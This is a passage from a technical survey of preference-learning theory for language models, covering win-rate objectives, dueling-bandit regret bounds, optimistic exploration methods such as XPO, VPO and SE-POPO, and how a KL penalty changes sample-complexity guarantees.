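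Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give an independent argument based on two requirements for a measure of success. If a model always gives one response and its opponent always gives another, the measure must increase with the probability that people prefer the model's response. It must also weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. The only measures that satisfy both requirements have the form

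$$\mathbb E\big[h\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $h$ is any strictly increasing function, $y$ comes from the model and $y'$ from the opponent. The ordinary win rate uses $h(p)=p$.

This doesn't rule out expected reward. Under Bradley–Terry, $h(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ converts the probability of winning, $p$, into the reward gap, so the measure is average reward minus a constant. Expected reward and win rate differ in how much weight they give strong preferences, because the win rate levels off as the reward gap grows.

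Zhang and Ranganath also show that, under Bradley–Terry, the same policy is optimal for every choice of $h$. The choice between these measures therefore matters only for imperfect policies, which are the ones regret bounds describe.

Their argument doesn't fully support Sriraman and Block's definition. When people's choices are noisy, a direct comparison of true rewards counts both a 51% preference and a 99% preference as a full win. This makes $h$ a step function, which is not strictly increasing. The definition meets both requirements only if the better response always wins.

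The case for expected reward is that some losses matter much more than others. Hsu and colleagues treat the policy with the highest expected true reward as ideal, and a developer worried about fatal medical advice has good reason to agree. But comparisons provide little information about the size of large losses.

One alternative is to ask people how much better a response is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) calls this cardinal feedback, as opposed to the ordinal feedback of plain comparisons. It reports that models trained with cardinal feedback got better ratings and scored higher on preference-based benchmarks, so collecting magnitudes need not lower win rate. It also suggests studying other ways to elicit magnitudes, such as asking what people would pay from a fixed budget.

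Win rate is a reasonable objective if all lost comparisons are about equally bad, as when users choose between two styles of summary. If a few responses could do serious harm, a developer needs a separate limit on that harm. The top-$1/M$ rule provides one because it makes no response more than $M$ times as likely, so the expected harm is at most $M$ times the reference policy's, however wrong the learned reward is. In the fatal-dose example, the reference policy's expected harm is 0.1 per response, so the limit at $M=100$ is 10, and the rule reaches it. Keeping the expected harm below 1 would require an $M$ below 10, which limits the win rate to about 54%.

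## Can collecting new comparisons replace coverage?

Collecting new comparisons can partly replace coverage, because a learner that chooses which responses people compare next can gather more data where it has too little. If the reward is linear in known features and the learner may show any response, its regret bound does not depend on how well the reference policy covers good responses. The guarantees for language models are weaker, and responses that the model almost never writes still don't get compared.

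### Charging for both responses

In each round a prompt $x_t$ arrives, the learner shows two responses $y_t^1$ and $y_t^2$, a person picks one, and the learner updates its estimate. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, define the regret over $T$ rounds as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r^*(x_t,y_t^*)-\frac{r^*(x_t,y_t^1)+r^*(x_t,y_t^2)}{2}\right],$$

where $y_t^*$ is the best response to $x_t$. This is the *dueling regret*. A learner that always pairs the best response with one that is worse by 1 pays 0.5 in every round, even if it has long known which is better. To pay nothing it has to show two equally good responses, and if it shows the same response twice, the comparison contains no information.

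Low dueling regret implies a good final policy, but the reverse does not hold. A developer who collected a million comparisons on randomly chosen pairs could end up with an excellent policy and very large dueling regret.

### Comparing the most uncertain pair

MaxInP, which Saha published in 2021, is an algorithm for linear rewards that keeps a set of promising responses and compares an informative pair from it. Suppose there are $d$ features and every feature vector has length at most 1. Let $z_s$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in round $s$, and let

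$$V_t=4I+\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top,\qquad w_t(y,y')=\sqrt{z^\top V_t^{-1}z},\quad z=\phi(x_t,y)-\phi(x_t,y').$$

The *width* $w_t(y,y')$ is large if few earlier comparisons measured the direction that separates $y$ from $y'$. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit the weights to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set. With high probability, the fitted reward gap between any two responses is within $b\,w_t(y,y')$ of the true gap, where $b$ is of order $\sqrt d/\gamma$ and $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible gap.
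3. Discard every response that is clearly inferior, meaning that its fitted reward is more than $b\,w_t$ below that of some other response.
4. Show the remaining pair with the largest width.
5. Add the result to the data and repeat.

In the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, one unlucky comparison made the greedy policy return $y_1$, and further comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ never corrected it. A greedy learner that compared two draws from its own policy would compare $y_1$ with itself and learn nothing. The algorithm instead compares the pairs with the largest widths, which here are those that differ in the badly measured feature, such as $y_1$ and $y_3$. The better response, $y_3$, wins 71% of the time. After 100 comparisons of this pair, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.22 against a true gap of 0.9, which is small enough to correct the mistake. Those rounds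 add 0.55 each to the regret, or 55 in total.

The regret in one round is easy to bound if the confidence set is correct, because the best response then survives step 3. Any other survivor has a fitted reward at most $b\,w_t$ below that of the best response, and the fit can be off by another $b\,w_t$, so its true shortfall is at most $2b\,w_t$. Since the learner shows the pair with the largest width, the shortfall of both responses is at most $2b$ times the width of the pair shown. The regret is therefore large only in rounds where the comparison is informative.

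### Why the uncertainty runs out

If all comparisons measure a single direction, the squared width after $k$ of them is about $1/k$, and the squared widths add up to about $\log k$. If $T$ comparisons are spread evenly over $d$ separate directions, the sum is about $d\log(T/d)$.

The *elliptical-potential argument* extends this to directions that overlap. A comparison with squared width $w_t^2$ multiplies the determinant of $V_t$ by exactly $1+w_t^2$. The determinant starts at $4^d$ and can't exceed $(4+4T/d)^d$, which implies

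$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t^2\;\le\;2d\log\!\left(1+\frac Td\right).$$

(The confidence set is an ellipsoid, and its volume shrinks as the determinant grows.) For a given sum of squares, the sum of the widths is largest when all widths are equal, so

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2b\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)},$$

which is of order $d\sqrt T/\gamma$ up to logarithms.

The theorem is much more informative about how regret grows than about its size. With $d=100$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$, $d\sqrt T$ is 100,000, or 0.1 per round. That figure leaves out the factor $2\sqrt{2\log(1+T/d)}$, which is 8.6, and $1/\gamma$, which is about 5 if reward gaps go up to 1. With both included and $b=\sqrt d/\gamma$ exactly, the bound is 4.4 per round, although no response can fall short by more than 1. The bound drops below 1 only after about 26 million comparisons.

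The $d\sqrt T$ rate can't be improved in general, because it matches a known lower bound for problems with exponentially many responses, as *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023) notes. If each prompt has only $K$ possible responses, other algorithms in the comparison by Li and colleagues reach $\sqrt{dT\log K}$. With $K=16$, the bound is 0.017 per round, again ignoring constants.

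These bounds don't depend on the reference policy, whereas the offline bounds include a coverage factor. But the algorithm has to examine every allowed response, and a language model can write too many to list. If a developer samples 16 candidates from the model and runs the algorithm on those, the regret is relative to the best of the 16. How good that candidate is still depends on coverage.

### Sharper bounds and what they assume

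*Variance-Aware Regret Bounds* replaces the $\sqrt T$ in the regret bound with the square root of the total variance of the comparisons. A comparison that one response wins with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. If people never make mistakes, the regret is of order $d$ for any number of rounds.

But under Bradley–Terry, this gain shrinks as the learner improves. Preference labels have low variance only when the reward gap is large, and a good learner mostly shows pairs of nearly equal quality, where the variance is close to 0.25. The bound helps most if people choose reliably even between responses of similar quality, which Bradley–Terry rules out.

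Other bounds limit how many labels the learner requests. Sekhari and co-authors proved one in 2023, but Ji and colleagues point out that its regret bound grows with the number of possible responses, and they prove a regret bound that does not. They assume that on every prompt, each response is either the best or worse than the best by at least a gap $\Delta>0$. Their algorithm requests a label only if the pair's width exceeds a threshold of order $\Delta/\sqrt d$.

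The elliptical-potential argument explains why this works. Below the threshold, the possible error is smaller than $\Delta$, so the response that looks best is the best and choosing it adds no regret. Above the threshold, each comparison adds at least $\Delta^2/d$ to a total that can only reach order $d$. The algorithm therefore needs at most about $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels, and its regret is about $d^2/\Delta$ regardless of $T$. With $d=100$ and $\Delta=0.1$, it would need up to about a million labels and have a regret of about 100,000. This regret counts only the first response shown.

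The gap assumption suits a small set of distinct options better than free text. Changing one word of an answer may change its reward by 0.001, and a gap of $\Delta=0.001$ would raise the bound to 10 billion labels.

The practical version, called ADPO, collects labels for uncertain pairs and trains on the model's own predictions for the rest. Ji and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B-beta, a seven-billion-parameter model, with a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. ADPO used about half the labels, and the resulting model scored 0.35% higher on public benchmarks than one trained with ordinary DPO. This shows that active selection can reduce the number of labels needed. Because the pairs came from an existing dataset, the experiment doesn't show whether active selection can make up for missing responses.

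*Thompson sampling* uses random draws to choose which responses to compare, instead of searching for the most uncertain pair. In Li and colleagues' version, the learner draws two weight vectors, each from a distribution that favours weights consistent with the data, and shows the highest-scoring response under each. When the data don't settle which response is best, the two vectors often give different top responses, and the learner compares those.

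Standard Thompson sampling has a suboptimal worst-case regret rate even when the learner observes rewards directly. To correct this, Li and colleagues add a term that favours weights under which some response would have been much better than the opponent shown. They prove expected regret of order $d\sqrt T$. On synthetic data, their method had much lower regret than MaxInP and three other algorithms. It still needs known features and a way to find the top-ranked response for each draw of the weights.

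*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) drops the fixed features and fits the reward with a neural network. Its regret bound is of order $d\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}+\sqrt{dT}$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the comparison in round $t$. The proof requires a network whose width grows like $T^6$, down from $T^{14}$ in earlier work. For 1,000 comparisons, the width would be about $10^{18}$, so the theorem does not cover any network developers could build, although the algorithm did well in the paper's experiments.

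Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, allow general preference relations and a continuous range of actions. Their algorithm needs only an *offline regression oracle*, a routine that fits a function to a fixed dataset. This is far more practical for complex models than the online optimisation that earlier methods relied on. The regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$. This rate is not directly comparable with $d\sqrt T$, because the lower bound rules out improving $d\sqrt T$ to $\sqrt{dT}$ for linear rewards with exponentially many responses.

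All these results assume that choices are random but honest, so adversarial labels need separate treatment. If the objective includes a KL penalty, regret can grow even more slowly, logarithmically in $T$.

### Adding optimism to the preference loss

Online DPO collects new comparisons for a language model without any exploration method. It repeatedly samples two responses from the current model, asks which is better, and retrains on all the data so far. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) show in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail even with only two possible responses. If the reference policy rarely gives the better one, then with constant probability every policy up to round $\frac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8, measured as reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. That is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$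 and 36 billion at $\beta=0.005$.

Their method, XPO, compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy and adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the response from the reference policy in comparison $i$. Training minimises the new loss, so the extra term pushes down the probability of typical reference responses.

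This is a form of optimism because of how DPO represents rewards. The reward implied by a policy is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt, which equals the highest attainable value of reward minus KL penalty. If $\pi$ gives $\tilde y_i$ a lower probability while the implied reward of $\tilde y_i$ stays the same, the constant must be larger. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favors one that implies some response is much better than the typical one. If no such response exists, the next comparisons reveal the error.

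After $T$ rounds, the shortfall of the best policy found is at most of order

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}}$$

up to a further logarithm, where $V_{\max}$, $R_{\max}$ and $|\Pi|$ have the same meaning as in the $\chi$PO bound. The new quantity is *coverability*:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

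$C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible data distribution $\mu$ would cover all the policies under consideration. The learner doesn't need to know $\mu$. With two possible responses, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most 2 even if the reference policy gives one of them a probability of one in a billion, because $\mu$ can give each response half the probability.

Collecting new comparisons replaces coverage by the reference policy with a condition on the set of policies. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is never larger than the number of possible responses or the number of policies, but both are enormous for a language model. The bound is useful only if the policies overlap heavily, which nobody has shown for a real model. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Xie and colleagues note that the optimism term makes the loss non-convex and that minimizing it probably gets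 harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), add the bonus directly to the training objective. VPO chooses the reward that minimises the preference loss minus $\alpha$ times the highest attainable value under that reward. Comparisons don't determine the level of the reward, so adding a constant to every reward would increase the bonus without changing the preference loss. VPO prevents this by requiring rewards to average zero under a fixed *calibration distribution*. Reversing the sign of the bonus gives a pessimistic method for fixed datasets.

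VPO's online regret for linear rewards grows like $\sqrt T$ multiplied by $e^{2C+C/\beta}$, where $C$ is an upper limit on the norm of the weight vector. With $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponential factor is about 160,000.

### Choosing a stronger opponent

XPO's bound still contains $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which comes from comparisons so one-sided that they reveal little about the size of the reward gap. Xie and colleagues called this factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that an online learner can avoid it by choosing which responses to compare. If the second response always comes from a weak reference policy, the first wins nearly every time, whether it is good or the best possible.

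The SE-POPO algorithm works in stages. Within a stage, one fixed policy, the opponent, always generates the second response. The learner looks for a policy that beats this opponent almost as often as the best policy would. The bonus favours rewards that predict a high win rate against the opponent. The policy found in one stage becomes the opponent in the next.

Suppose the reference response has reward 0, the best response has reward 5, and each stage gets within 5 percentage points of the best achievable win rate.

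| Stage | Opponent's reward | Best response's win rate | Win rate reached | Reward reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 89.9% | 84.9% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 61.3% | 56.3% | 4.8 |

To guarantee a reward of 4.8 with the original opponent, the learner would need a win rate within 0.15 percentage points of the best. The error in the theorem shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so this would take about 350 times as many comparisons as the three stages combined.

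The proof relies on a lemma that if a single response's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, its regret is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate. About $R_{\max}$ stages are enough to make the opponent that strong. Reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $dR_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Increasing the reward range from 1 to 5 multiplies this bound by about 78,000, and it multiplies XPO's bound by about 220 million if $V_{\max}$ grows in proportion. Increasing the range from 1 to 10 multiplies them by 10 million and about $4\times10^{17}$.

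In this theorem, $d$ means something different from before. Chen and colleagues assume that the *probability* of winning is linear in $d$ known features of the prompt and both responses. When the reward is linear in a few features, the probability generally isn't linear in them, because the logistic function is curved, so this assumption could require many more features. Chen and colleagues also extend the result to other preference models, using a more general complexity measure.

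*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that the exponential waits in the bounds for earlier methods can actually occur. Its example for VPO has three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. Suppose the calibration distribution gives the good response more than half its weight, and the first comparison does not include that response. The bonus is then largest for a reward function that gives the good response the lowest possible reward and the others a high one. As a result, the policy keeps comparing the two bad responses and almost never samples the good one. With probability at least 16%, it stays at least 1/2 short of the optimum for $\frac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward that the algorithm allows. With $r_{\max}=1$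 and $\beta=0.05$, that is 240 million rounds. The reference policy sampled the good response a third of the time, so exploration in this case removed coverage that existed at the start.

A second example applies to methods that, like XPO, take the second response in each comparison from the reference policy. In this example, the reference policy nearly always gives a terrible response. The learner can't tell which of two good responses is better because both beat the terrible one every time. This can last for thousands of rounds when the largest reward is 10. However, the proven loss is small, at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1/64.

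Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and recalibrate the bonus each round. Their regret bound grows like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ and depends only polynomially on the other quantities. At $\beta=0.02$, close to the setting used for InstructGPT, the exponent is 0.505. But they prove this only for a problem with no prompts and a finite list of $A$ responses. Even without a KL penalty, the bound contains a term of order $A^2\sqrt T$, so with 1,000 responses it guarantees an average regret below 1 only after about $10^{12}$ comparisons.

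### Tests on language models

Xie and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three large batches, using preferences from a preference model instead of people. On two tests of chat ability, XPO had higher win rates than an otherwise identical DPO run: 29.4% against 27.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and 27.2% against 24.9% on Arena-Hard. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 73.5% before training, 76.0% after XPO and 72.9% after DPO. They warn that repeating a run with another random seed can change the chat win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead on either chat test.

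Chen and colleagues ran a similar three-batch comparison with SE-POPO:

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% |

The same reward model supplied the training labels and judged responses to the held-out prompts, while AlpacaEval 2 uses a different judge. Chen and colleagues consider the held-out test closer to real use, and SE-POPO leads XPO by only 0.3 points on it. SE-POPO's answers were also about 4% longer than DPO's. The version they ran omits part of the bonus because sampling new responses during training was too slow.

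They also used DPO to test the choice of opponent directly. After three batches, the model's win rate against the base model was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the base model. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but the average rewards reported for the two runs contradict the paper's description and may have been swapped.

In Cen and colleagues' online experiments, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's during training but ended higher. On a synthetic problem with ten responses, VPO had slightly more regret over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. The three language-model tests are consistent with a modest benefit from optimism, but they are too short to test the predicted exponential differences, and their labels came from models.

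### The price of exploring, and its limits

An exploring learner deliberately shows people some responses with lower estimated reward. No algorithm can avoid this altogether, since the $d\sqrt T$ lower bound applies to all of them. When users make the comparisons, they receive the bad answers, and the most uncertain answers tend to be the unusual ones. For example, the learner may recommend an uncommon drug dose to someone because its reward is uncertain. Dueling regret adds that recommendation to the same total as a slightly clumsy sentence, weighted only by its reward, so a developer who wants to rule out dangerous experiments has to restrict the allowed responses beforehand.

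In practice, exploration is also limited to what the model writes. The linear algorithms consider every response on the list, however improbable, but a language model has to generate a response before anyone can compare it. Suppose the model takes some approach, such as admitting that a question has no known answer, once in a million responses. Three batches of 20,000 prompts with two responses each, about the scale of Xie and colleagues' experiment, would have only an 11% chance of including that approach.

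The optimism term may raise this probability indirectly, by lowering the probability of typical responses. The freed probability could go to the unusual approach, but it could also go to longer answers or gibberish, depending on the network's architecture and training. The theorem for XPO avoids this problem by assuming exact minimisation over all policies under consideration. To reliably get comparisons of responses that use the unusual approach, a developer can supply those responses directly, for example by having experts write them or by sampling from a different model.

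## What does a KL penalty change in the guarantee?

A KL penalty changes the policy that regret is measured against, from the one with the highest reward to the one that best balances high reward with closeness to the reference policy. Regret against this balanced policy shrinks like $1/n$ in the number of comparisons instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and over $T$ rounds it adds up to order $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$. These faster rates don't carry over to reward alone, because a policy can have zero regret against the balanced policy and still almost never give the better response.

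### The penalised objective and its optimum

Xiong and colleagues brought the penalty into the theory because a policy that only maximises reward can be a bad language model. The best policy for a "safety reward", for example, may refuse to answer anything. They made the developers' actual training objective the measure of success:

$$J_\beta(\pi;x)=J(\pi;x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

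(They write $\eta$ for $\beta$, while most later papers write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, so a large $\eta$ can mean a strong penalty or a weak one.)

To find the best policy, reweight the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

Solving this for the reward gives the expression that DPO uses, $r^*=\beta\log(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute that into the objective, the reference policy cancels:

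$$J_\beta(\pi;x)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*_\beta$. So $\pi^*_\beta$ is the unique optimum, and the *penalised regret* of any policy is exactly

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\pi;x)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

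With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is random. If one response's reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, the odds of choosing it over the other are $e\approx2.7$ times the odds under the reference policy.

### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

The learner doesn't know $r^*$, so it puts the learned reward $\hat r$ into the same formula and gets a policy $\hat\pi$. Let $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$ be the error. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents the older way of bounding the regret of $\hat\pi$ alongside a new one.

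In the older argument, $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the learned reward, so its regret is at most the learned reward's error on the optimal policy's responses plus the error on $\hat\pi$'s responses. The bound is linear in these errors, so with a typical error of order $1/\sqrt n$, reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. The KL terms cancel, so the bound is no better than without a penalty.

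The newer argument keeps them and gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\hat\pi;x)\;\le\;\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\gamma}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big],$$

where $\pi_\gamma$ is the optimal policy for some mixture of the true and learned rewards. For small errors, the regret is about half the variance of $\Delta$ divided by $\beta$.

The square appears because the penalized objective is smooth and has zero slope at its maximum, $\pi^*_\beta$, so a small change in the policy lowers the objective roughly in proportion to the square of its size. Without a penalty, the objective is linear in the policy, and the optimal policy always gives the best response. A small error in the estimated rewards that ranks another response first makes the policy switch to it completely, and the loss can be as large as the error.

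Suppose two responses have a reward gap of 1, and the reference policy gives the better one 1% of the time. At $\beta=0.2$, overestimating the gap by 0.1 gives a penalised regret of 0.0055. Halving the error to 0.05 reduces the regret to 0.0014, about a quarter as much.

Since the squared error shrinks like $1/n$, the regret does too. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 10 times as many comparisons, instead of 100 times without the penalty. In online learning, a squared error of order $1/t$ in round $t$ adds up to about $\log T$. The elliptical-potential argument gives the same logarithm because penalised regret sums the squared widths, while plain regret grows like $\sqrt T$ because it sums the widths themselves.

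### How much coverage the fast rate needs

The new bound averages over the responses of $\pi_\gamma$, a policy that depends on the unknown true reward. A proof therefore has to show that the data cover $\pi_\gamma$.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues do this by having the reference policy cover every response. Their coefficient $D^2$ measures how many times larger the squared error can be on a single response than on average over the reference policy's responses. For a plain list of responses to one prompt, $D^2$ is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. With linear rewards and a well-designed reference policy, it can be as low as order $d$, where $d$ is the number of features.

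Their algorithm collects comparisons in two batches. The first uses about $D^2/\beta^2$ comparisons of responses from the reference policy, enough to bring the error below $\beta$ on every response. The policy fitted to this batch then gives every response a probability within a constant factor of its probability under $\pi_\gamma$. The second batch can therefore use responses from the fitted policy, and about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons are enough.

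With $D^2=1{,}000$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the batches have 100,000 and 10,000 comparisons, or 110,000 in total. If coverage multiplied the second batch's size instead of adding to it, the total would be 10 million. These figures leave out the complexity of the reward class and the usual Bradley–Terry factor, which is $e^B$ here for rewards up to $B$.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fixed dataset needs to cover only one policy, the penalised optimum $\pi^*_\beta$. Its method is pessimistic, meaning that the learned reward is below the true one on every response. Moving from $\pi^*_\beta$ towards $\hat\pi$ then takes probability away from the responses whose rewards are underestimated most. Those responses have the largest squared errors, so the average squared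 error is highest under $\pi^*_\beta$, and the bound no longer depends on the unknown $\pi_\gamma$. The method needs about $D_*^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples, where $D_*^2$ averages the same ratio over the responses of $\pi^*_\beta$.

They also prove that coverage has to multiply the number of samples in this setting. Let $C^*$ be the uniform coverage coefficient of $\pi^*_\beta$, the most by which it multiplies any response's probability. On some problem every method needs at least order

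$$C^*\min\left\{\frac1{\beta\varepsilon},\,\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

samples. If rewards run from 0 to 1, $C^*$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so a strong penalty keeps it small. (With a chi-squared penalty, the dependence on coverage disappears altogether, again for regret in the penalised objective.)

### Sampling greedily

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner can do without either the added caution or the carefully planned first batch used by the methods so far. In each round, their algorithm takes one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, gets a preference between them, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and puts the fitted reward directly into the formula for $\pi^*_\beta$, without confidence bounds.

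The KL penalty keeps every candidate policy close to the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, no candidate raises or lowers the probability of any response by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so the learner never entirely stops sampling a response.

In the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, the unlucky comparison makes the bad response $y_1$ look best. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the greedy policy still returns one of the good responses, $y_3$ or $y_4$, 20% of the time, and the resulting comparisons soon correct the mistake. At $\beta=0.1$, it returns one of them only about once in 800,000 responses. Taking the second response from the reference policy fixes this here, but it wouldn't help with a response that the reference policy hardly ever gives.

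The regret bound of Wu and colleagues grows like $\log T$ but also contains the *eluder dimension*, a measure of how long a class of reward functions can keep surprising the learner. Consider two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the class, and let $g_i$ be the amount by which they disagree about the reward gap in comparison $i$. The uncertainty of the next comparison is

$$U_t=\max_{R_1,R_2}\frac{|g_t|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}g_i^2}},$$

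where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. It is large if two functions that agreed on all earlier comparisons can disagree about this one. The eluder dimension $d_E$ is the largest total that $\min\{1,U_t^2\}$ can reach over $T$ rounds, whatever the sequence of prompts and responses. For linear rewards, $U_t$ is essentially the width from the previous section, and $d_E$ is of order $d\log T$. For richer classes it can be very large.

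Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove $d_E$ from the bound for the same algorithm. Any two candidate policies differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\beta}$ on any response, so the data from every past round cover the current policy to that extent. The average squared error in round $t$ is then at most of order $e^{2/\beta}/t$, however many ways the reward functions have of disagreeing. Under Bradley–Terry this leads to a total regret of order

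$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}}\beta\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}\delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of reward functions and $1-\delta$ the probability with which the bound holds.

They compare it with an optimistic algorithm. Up to logarithms, its regret is at most the smaller of $d_E/\beta$ and $\sqrt{d_ET}$, with no exponential factor. The greedy bound is better only if $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ is smaller than $d_E$. For a million rounds that means:

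| $\beta$ | $e^{2/\beta}$ | Greedy bound is better if $d_E$ exceeds about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 750 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1 | 490 million | 6.7 billion |

At $\beta=0.02$, close to InstructGPT's setting, the exponential factor is about $10^{43}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any number of comparisons people could make. Some of this factor may come from a loose proof, but in Xie and colleagues' example, online DPO stalls for $\frac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. This suggests that greedy learners risk exponentially long delays when the penalty is weak.

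Wang and colleagues also ran greedy and optimistic algorithms for 5,000 rounds on a synthetic problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. The learner observed rewards directly instead of comparisons. The greedy method had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but the optimistic method had lower regret under weaker ones. This agrees with the theory, though the problem was far smaller than any language model's.

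### The fast rate starts only below β

The lower bounds contain the smaller of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, which is the fast rate, and $1/\varepsilon^2$. The fast rate is smaller only when $\varepsilon<\beta$, so a developer who wants a penalised regret of 0.1 with $\beta=0.02$ gets no benefit from it.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out both regimes for $S$ prompts with $A$ possible responses each, using a fixed dataset of noisy ratings. Ignoring logarithms, a pessimistic method has a penalised regret of at most

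$$\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n}\ \text{ if }\ \beta\ge\sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}n},\qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}n}\ \text{ if }\ \beta\ \text{is smaller}.$$

No method can do much better in either regime. In the two-response problem above, $C^*$ is close to 100 at $\beta=0.1$, so the fast rate starts after about 20,000 ratings. At $\beta=0.01$ it starts after about 2 million.

The factor $A$ arises because a learner with a penalty has to get the probability of every response about right, whereas with plain reward it only has to find one good response. In the problem that Ji and colleagues construct for strong penalties, many responses are slightly better or slightly worse than average, and each one the learner misjudges adds to the regret. Even as $\beta$ goes to zero, if several responses tie for best, the penalised optimum divides its probability among them in the same proportions as the reference policy.

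### What zero penalised regret is worth

In the same two-response problem, let the better response have reward 1 and the other reward 0. The optimum gives the better response odds of $e^{1/\beta}/99$, which leads to these results:

| $\beta$ | How often the zero-regret policy gives the better response | Its regret in plain reward | Penalised regret of the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.97 | 0.007 |
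| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.004 | 0.53 |

At $\beta=1$, a learner that reaches zero penalised regret still gives the worse response 97% of the time. The last column shows that the untrained model already has a penalised regret of only 0.007, so a theorem guaranteeing a penalised regret of at most 0.01 would hold without any training.

To convert the guarantee into plain reward, add the penalties back. The comparator's penalised reward can't exceed that of $\pi^*_\beta$, so for any comparator $\pi^*$,

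$$J(\pi^*;x)-J(\hat\pi;x)\;\le\;\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\hat\pi;x)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

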